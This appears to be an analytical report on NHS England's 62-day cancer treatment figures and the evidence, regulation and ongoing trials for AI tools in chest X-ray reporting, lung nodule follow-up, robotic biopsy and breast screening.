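In September 2026, 70.7% of patients in England started cancer treatment within 62 days, down from 71.9% in August, according to EconoTimes' *NHS England's 62-Day Cancer Treatment Rate Falls to 70.7%* (2026). The September figure is provisional. Every trust is supposed to reach 80% by March 2027, and the national target is 85% by March 2029.

These figures cover all cancers. The rate for lung cancer is probably lower, judging by LungIMPACT. Its median time from X-ray to urgent referral was 14 or 15 days, and its median time from X-ray to treatment was 72.5 or 76 days. The difference is about 60 days, which would mean that only a little over half of the patients met the target. This estimate is crude, because most of the people referred did not have lung cancer, and those who did may have been referred sooner, which would make their waits from referral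 to treatment longer than estimated.

The X-ray software can't do much to raise the national rate, even if it works well. If one in ten of the patients counted had lung cancer, and faster diagnosis raised their rate by 10 percentage points, the national rate would rise by one point. The NHS needs a rise of more than 14 points.

The starting point of the clock is a further obstacle. EconoTimes reports that the clock can start with an urgent referral for suspected cancer, a referral for breast symptoms, an urgent referral from screening, or a hospital consultant's decision to move a patient onto the urgent cancer pathway. A GP's request for a chest X-ray does not start it, so for a patient who has the X-ray first, time saved on the report usually doesn't count.

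A better pathway could make the statistic worse. Suppose a patient's X-ray report reaches the GP after a few days, the GP makes an urgent referral on day 15, and treatment starts on day 75. The NHS counts from the referral, so it records 60 days and the hospital has met the target.

The hospital then redesigns its pathway so that a consultant sees the suspicious X-ray on day 1 and puts the patient on the urgent pathway immediately. Treatment starts on day 65, ten days earlier than before. But the clock has now been running for 64 days, so the hospital has missed the target.

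But if the hospital does the CT scan before anyone makes the urgent referral, the wait for the scan doesn't count. The part of the wait that does count may also be shorter, because the patient arrives at the cancer clinic with the scan already done. Two hospitals that treat their patients equally fast can therefore report different results, depending on when they make the referral.

This makes the government's 62-day forecast difficult to test with the official figures, which could rise because of extra scanners or later referrals, or fall despite a real improvement. The time from the X-ray to the start of treatment would be a fairer measure, and hospitals can already calculate it for many patients. LungIMPACT's five trusts had the dates for 400 of their 558 people with lung cancer.

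## Trials still under way

The government announced £28.1 million in June 2026, including £8,136,409 for research. The NIHR shared the research money among six projects, which Clinical Services Journal's *NIHR funds six bold projects to slash NHS waiting times* describes. SMART-XR will test whether AI could report some chest X-rays without a clinician, and SWIFT LUNG will test software that estimates how likely a lung nodule is to be cancer. The other four don't concern cancer, although the government announced them in a press release about cancer diagnosis.

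None of the six trials will compare clinicians reading chest X-rays with AI against clinicians reading them without it, so they won't fill the gap in evidence that LungIMPACT left.

The last three rows of the table are publicly funded cancer projects that the government or the NHS announced earlier.

| Project | Design | Results expected |
|---|---|---|
| SMART-XR | AI readings compared with clinical review, on 12 months of chest X-rays from two trusts | No public date |
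| SWIFT LUNG | Stepped-wedge trial at three sites, over three years | About mid-2029 |
| SAMURAI-CT | Test of AI on head scans in four emergency departments | No public date |
| iHeF | Development and testing of a heart failure tool at one trust | No public date |
| Intelligent Navigation | Evaluation in one GP partnership | No public date |
| ORBIT | Digital therapy for tics in up to five trusts | No public date |
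| EDITH (breast screening) | Trial with nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites | No public date |
| AIR-SP | Computer platform for screening trials | Ready for research in 2027 |
| Robotic lung biopsy | 18-month pilot, starting at one trust | After mid-2027 |

The SWIFT LUNG date is an estimate, which assumes that its three years began with the June award.

### Could AI report some X-rays alone?

SMART-XR will run AI on a year of chest X-rays from Oxford University Hospitals and Manchester University NHS Foundation Trusts and compare the AI's readings with clinical review. It aims to find a threshold that separates the X-rays AI could report alone from those that still need a clinician.

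Harrison.ai, which sells Annalise, leads the project. According to Oxford University Hospitals' *OUH receives national funding for major AI projects* (2026), the trust is the lead site and sponsor, so it takes formal responsibility for the study. This gives some protection against bias, but the company has a lot to gain from a favourable result, because a hospital would probably pay more for software that replaces some of its reporting than for software that gives clinicians something extra to check.

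The team hasn't published its method for setting the threshold, but two NHS trusts have already used software that sorts X-rays in the way autonomous reporting would require. Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023) studied this software, which gives each GP-requested X-ray an abnormality score and labels those with the lowest scores "High Confidence Normal". Somerset began using it as an aid to clinicians in December 2022, and Calderdale and Huddersfield did the same in March 2023.

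Researchers could set a threshold by ranking a year of X-rays by score and choosing a value near the bottom. With a higher threshold, the AI reports more X-rays alone but also wrongly clears more abnormal ones. In the Frimley evaluation of qXR, about 238 X-rays fell below the strict threshold of 0.15, and none was abnormal.

Even with a perfect score on 238 X-rays, the AI's true error rate could be as high as about 1 in 80. As a rule of thumb, when there are no errors in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by *n*. To show that the AI wrongly clears fewer than 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 low-scoring X-rays without an error. SMART-XR may have that many, since the average English acute trust takes about 50,000 chest X-rays a year.

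Even a well-tested threshold might not suit other hospitals. In the Glasgow study, one threshold flagged far more X-rays than intended on a different set, which would only have meant extra work. Flagging too few would be more dangerous with autonomous reporting, because the AI would clear X-rays that the hospital had meant a clinician to read.

### How many mistakes would be acceptable?

No UK body seems to have set an acceptable error rate for autonomous reporting. The rate can't be zero, because some lung cancers are invisible on an X-ray. A fairer test is whether the AI misses more cancers than clinicians do when reporting the same images.

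LungIMPACT gives a rough idea of how many cancers autonomous reporting would miss that a clinician would catch. On its own, qXR would have wrongly cleared the 22 cancer patients whose X-rays only the clinician found abnormal, or about one for every 4,200 X-rays in the trial. The true number could be larger, because the clinicians could see qXR's results and may have looked less carefully when it found nothing. On the other hand, a hospital would presumably choose a stricter threshold for autonomous reporting than the one in LungIMPACT.

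If the AI reported 4,000 of every 10,000 X-rays alone, it would free about 107 hours of radiologists' time, at the pace of the Glasgow radiologist who estimated reporting 1,500 a week. The real saving would be smaller because clearly normal X-rays are the quickest to report. At LungIMPACT's rate, two or three people would have their cancer diagnosis delayed, possibly by months. Whether the time saved justifies these delays depends on how radiologists use it. If they used it to report CT scans sooner, other cancer patients could benefit.

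Comparing the AI with clinical review also has a weakness. A tumour that both the AI and the clinician miss counts as a correct result for the AI, and a tumour that only the AI finds counts as a false alarm. The Sheffield researchers avoided this problem by checking which patients were later diagnosed with cancer. The published descriptions of SMART-XR don't mention such a check, though the team may be planning one.

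### Autonomous reporting abroad

The Lithuanian company Oxipit sells ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays on its own if it finds nothing abnormal. Oxipit says customers outside the UK already use its autonomous technology.

Oxipit says its ChestLink software can handle up to 40% of normal chest X-rays, and that up to 80% of the X-rays at primary care centres may be normal. At those rates, ChestLink could report at most about a third of such a centre's X-rays. Both figures are the supplier's upper limits. Neither measures safety, so a hospital would also need to know how many abnormal X-rays the software clears by mistake.

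ChestLink has a class IIb CE mark for evaluating X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous Radiology AI*, a sceptical commentary on the approval by the consultancy Hardian Health, reported surprise and doubt among radiologists. The mark allows Oxipit to sell the product in Britain, but separate regulations govern who may interpret a medical X-ray.

### What UK rules allow

Those rules are the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, which the Care Quality Commission enforces in England. They allow only a suitably qualified and trained person to be responsible for the clinical evaluation of an X-ray, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*. AI can support that person's decision but can't legally replace it.

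Oxipit suggests that this barrier may be "a misunderstanding, or a mirage", because a hospital can have someone sign the AI's reports or review its results on a dashboard. But the hospital saves little time if that person looks properly at every X-ray. If they sign hundreds of reports without opening the images, they are responsible for the evaluation in name only, which the regulations probably do not allow.

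Hospitals might also be tempted to give the job to less qualified staff. Gleeson, speaking at a European radiology congress in March, warned that problems could follow if people used AI without national training, exams or quality control (AuntMinnieEurope, 2026).

Professional bodies agree with the official guidance. In January 2026, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* described autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced", though it accepted that AI could do more in time. The college wants regulators to demand more evidence for tools that are more autonomous or whose mistakes would be more serious. In a poll for the college, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology if clinicians had enough oversight.

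It is also unclear who would pay if an AI report missed a cancer. The college lists several proposals, including sharing liability between the manufacturer and either the trust or the government, and making the manufacturer alone liable when its AI works autonomously. Sole liability would give manufacturers a strong reason to set a cautious threshold, but it might also raise their prices.

The rules may become more flexible. According to HTN, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended a staged route to approval, in which hospitals that are ready for AI would use a product under extra controls while gathering evidence. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026.

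Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* reports that the commission also proposed a rule for AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. They would be given harder work only after they had performed well over time, much as doctors are. Chest X-ray software does one fixed task, so the proposal may not cover it, but a hospital could still apply the idea by letting the AI report only the clearest X-rays at first while clinicians checked a random sample.

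Accepting recommendations doesn't amend the radiation regulations. SMART-XR can go ahead under the current rules because clinicians also review the X-rays. Even if its results are excellent, hospitals would probably need a change in the law before they could stop reading the X-rays the AI had cleared.

### SWIFT LUNG and the Optellum software

SWIFT LUNG is testing software for a later step in the pathway, which uses CT scans instead of X-rays. The software, the Virtual Nodule Clinic from the Oxford company Optellum, searches written CT reports for patients with lung nodules and adds them to a follow-up list. It also analyses the CT image and scores the risk of cancer from 1 to 10. A dashboard tracks the patients and shows who has missed an appointment.

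Most lung nodules are harmless, but doctors have to follow up the suspicious ones. In the United States, 50% to 60% of people whose nodules are found by chance don't get the follow-up that guidelines recommend, according to research cited in *Real-world before-and-after evaluation of AI support for lung cancer diagnosis* (Lee, Borah and colleagues, 2026).

NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde leads the trial, which also includes NHS Highland and Oxford University Hospitals. The researchers will measure times to triage and diagnosis, and how promptly hospitals act on high-risk findings, according to the University of Glasgow's *New Glasgow study to use AI to improve lung cancer diagnosis* (2026). Futurescot reports that the sites will start using the software in stages. With only three sites, separating the software's effect from other local changes will be as hard as in Glasgow's RADICAL trial.

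Lee and colleagues published their before-and-after study of the same software in October 2026. They compared new patients seen at three American nodule clinics during a total of 12.5 months of software use with those seen in the same calendar months a year earlier.

| Measure | Before | With the software | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patients | 138 | 232 | 0.0002 |
| Patients who had a biopsy or surgery | 61 | 100 | 0.0085 |
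| Share of those patients whose final diagnosis was benign | 25% | 35% | 0.22 |
| Lung cancers diagnosed | 37 | 48 | 0.32 |
| Early-stage lung cancers | 18 | 30 | 0.13 |
| Median time from CT scan to diagnosis | 58 days | 57 days | 0.26 |

The clinics clearly became busier. They diagnosed 11 more cancers than before, but that increase could be due to chance, and the typical patient waited just as long for a diagnosis. There were also 20 more people who had a biopsy or surgery for something harmless.

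The results varied between clinics. At a regional hospital that previously had no system for identifying nodule patients, diagnoses rose from 3 to 10. At a community hospital, which had lost a major source of cancer referrals, diagnoses fell from 19 to 17. NHS hospitals that already track their nodule patients carefully may therefore gain less than the combined figures suggest.

Lee and colleagues emphasise that waits became more consistent. Before the software, the slowest quarter of patients waited at least 158 days for a diagnosis, and afterwards at least 85. But this comparison leaves out patients who waited more than two years. Including them raises the later figure to 116 days and leaves the earlier one unchanged. The software may have added some of those very long waits by finding patients whose old scans had been forgotten, which would be a benefit.

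The study had no comparison clinics, and the researchers didn't consistently track how many scans the hospitals did or how many patients the clinics could see. Optellum, which employs some of the authors, helped to design the study, analyse the data, interpret the results and write the paper, so SWIFT LUNG needs to produce its own evidence on NHS patients.

Two other studies of Optellum's software may help. The Health Research Authority's *DOLCE* describes an earlier NHS study of how the software's risk score affects costs, the use of services and patients' outcomes. Its contact is LungIMPACT's David Baldwin. In the United States, Penn Medicine is randomising patients with nodules to usual care with or without the software, according to MedPath's *Assessment of a Radiomics-based Computer-Aided Diagnosis Tool for Pulmonary nodulES*. That trial is the better test of whether the software changes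 clinicians' decisions, because both groups attend the same clinics at the same time.

### A robot for the biopsy

A pilot that began in January 2026 at Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust in London uses the same Optellum software to pick out the nodules most likely to be cancer. A doctor then uses a robotic system called Ion to steer a very thin tube through the airways and take a sample. Ion can reach nodules as small as 6 mm, according to NHS England's *NHS launches trailblazing AI and robot pilot to spot lung cancer sooner* (2026).

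Saving time at the biopsy stage is more promising than saving it on the X-ray report, because the biopsy falls within the long wait between CT scan and diagnosis that LungIMPACT found. NHS England thinks a single half-hour biopsy could spare many patients weeks of repeat scans and procedures.

The team had done about 300 robotic biopsies by the launch, and 215 people later had cancer treatment. This suggests that doctors were mostly choosing the right patients, but without a comparison group it doesn't show that anyone was treated sooner or that the AI helped choose the patients. NHS England says any claims about survival, waiting times or cost-effectiveness must wait until the pilot is complete.

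The pilot is due to last 18 months and expand to King's College Hospital and to Lewisham and Greenwich, according to Digital Health's *NHS AI and robot pilot to help detect lung cancer sooner* (2026). If it succeeds, the NHS will use the evidence to develop a national policy on paying for robotic biopsies.

### The four projects that aren't about cancer

SAMURAI-CT is testing AI that looks for serious findings on head CT scans, in emergency departments in Oxford, Berkshire, Derby and Burton, and Glasgow. The aim is to help radiologists diagnose patients faster and more accurately, and to cut by at least 20% the time it takes to discharge patients with normal scans. It is the only one of the four trials with a published numerical target.

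iHeF, led by Queen Mary University of London, analyses electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. It is meant to identify people who don't need an ultrasound scan for heart failure, so that those who do can have one sooner. The team is still refining the tool at Barts Health and testing it for regulatory approval, so it is further from routine use than the X-ray software.

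Intelligent Navigation sorts urgent requests to GPs. Patients describe their symptoms in a text-based service opened from the NHS App, and the AI uses their answers and medical history to help decide who should be seen first. At a GP partnership in East Sussex, University of Oxford researchers will test whether it shortens waits and is good value.

ORBIT is a digital therapy that helps young people manage tics. The University of Nottingham is combining it with an educational programme and testing the two in ordinary services, aiming for NICE approval. The plan covers up to five trusts, but the published list has six organisations, two of which are regional health boards that plan and pay for care.

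### Breast screening

A much larger cancer trial, EDITH, will test AI on mammograms, the X-rays used in breast screening. Two specialists currently read each mammogram. With AI, one specialist might be enough, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025). The NIHR is providing £11 million, more than it gave the six June projects combined.

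The EDITH trial has to be large because a small loss of accuracy could lead to deaths without being obvious at any one hospital. Breast screening in England involves about 2.1 million screens a year and prevents around 1,300 deaths, or one for every 1,600 screens. Even if the trial succeeds, it won't show that AI can safely report chest X-rays on its own, because a specialist will still read every mammogram.

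The government announced the EDITH trial in February 2025 and in September promised a computer platform, AIR-SP, to support it. NHS England is building the platform with nearly £6 million from the NIHR. AIR-SP will hold several AI tools in one place and connect them to every trust, according to the UK government's *AI to be trialled at unprecedented scale across NHS screening*. The platform isn't due until 2027, so full results from EDITH seem unlikely before 2028.

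A study across several trusts can currently need up to £3.5 million of temporary IT. The government expects AIR-SP to save £2 million to £3 million per study, so it would pay for itself after two or three studies. It could also avoid some of the repeated technical work that delayed the first chest X-ray rollout. But AIR-SP is for screening research, so trusts still waiting for chest X-ray software will have to connect that software to their own systems.
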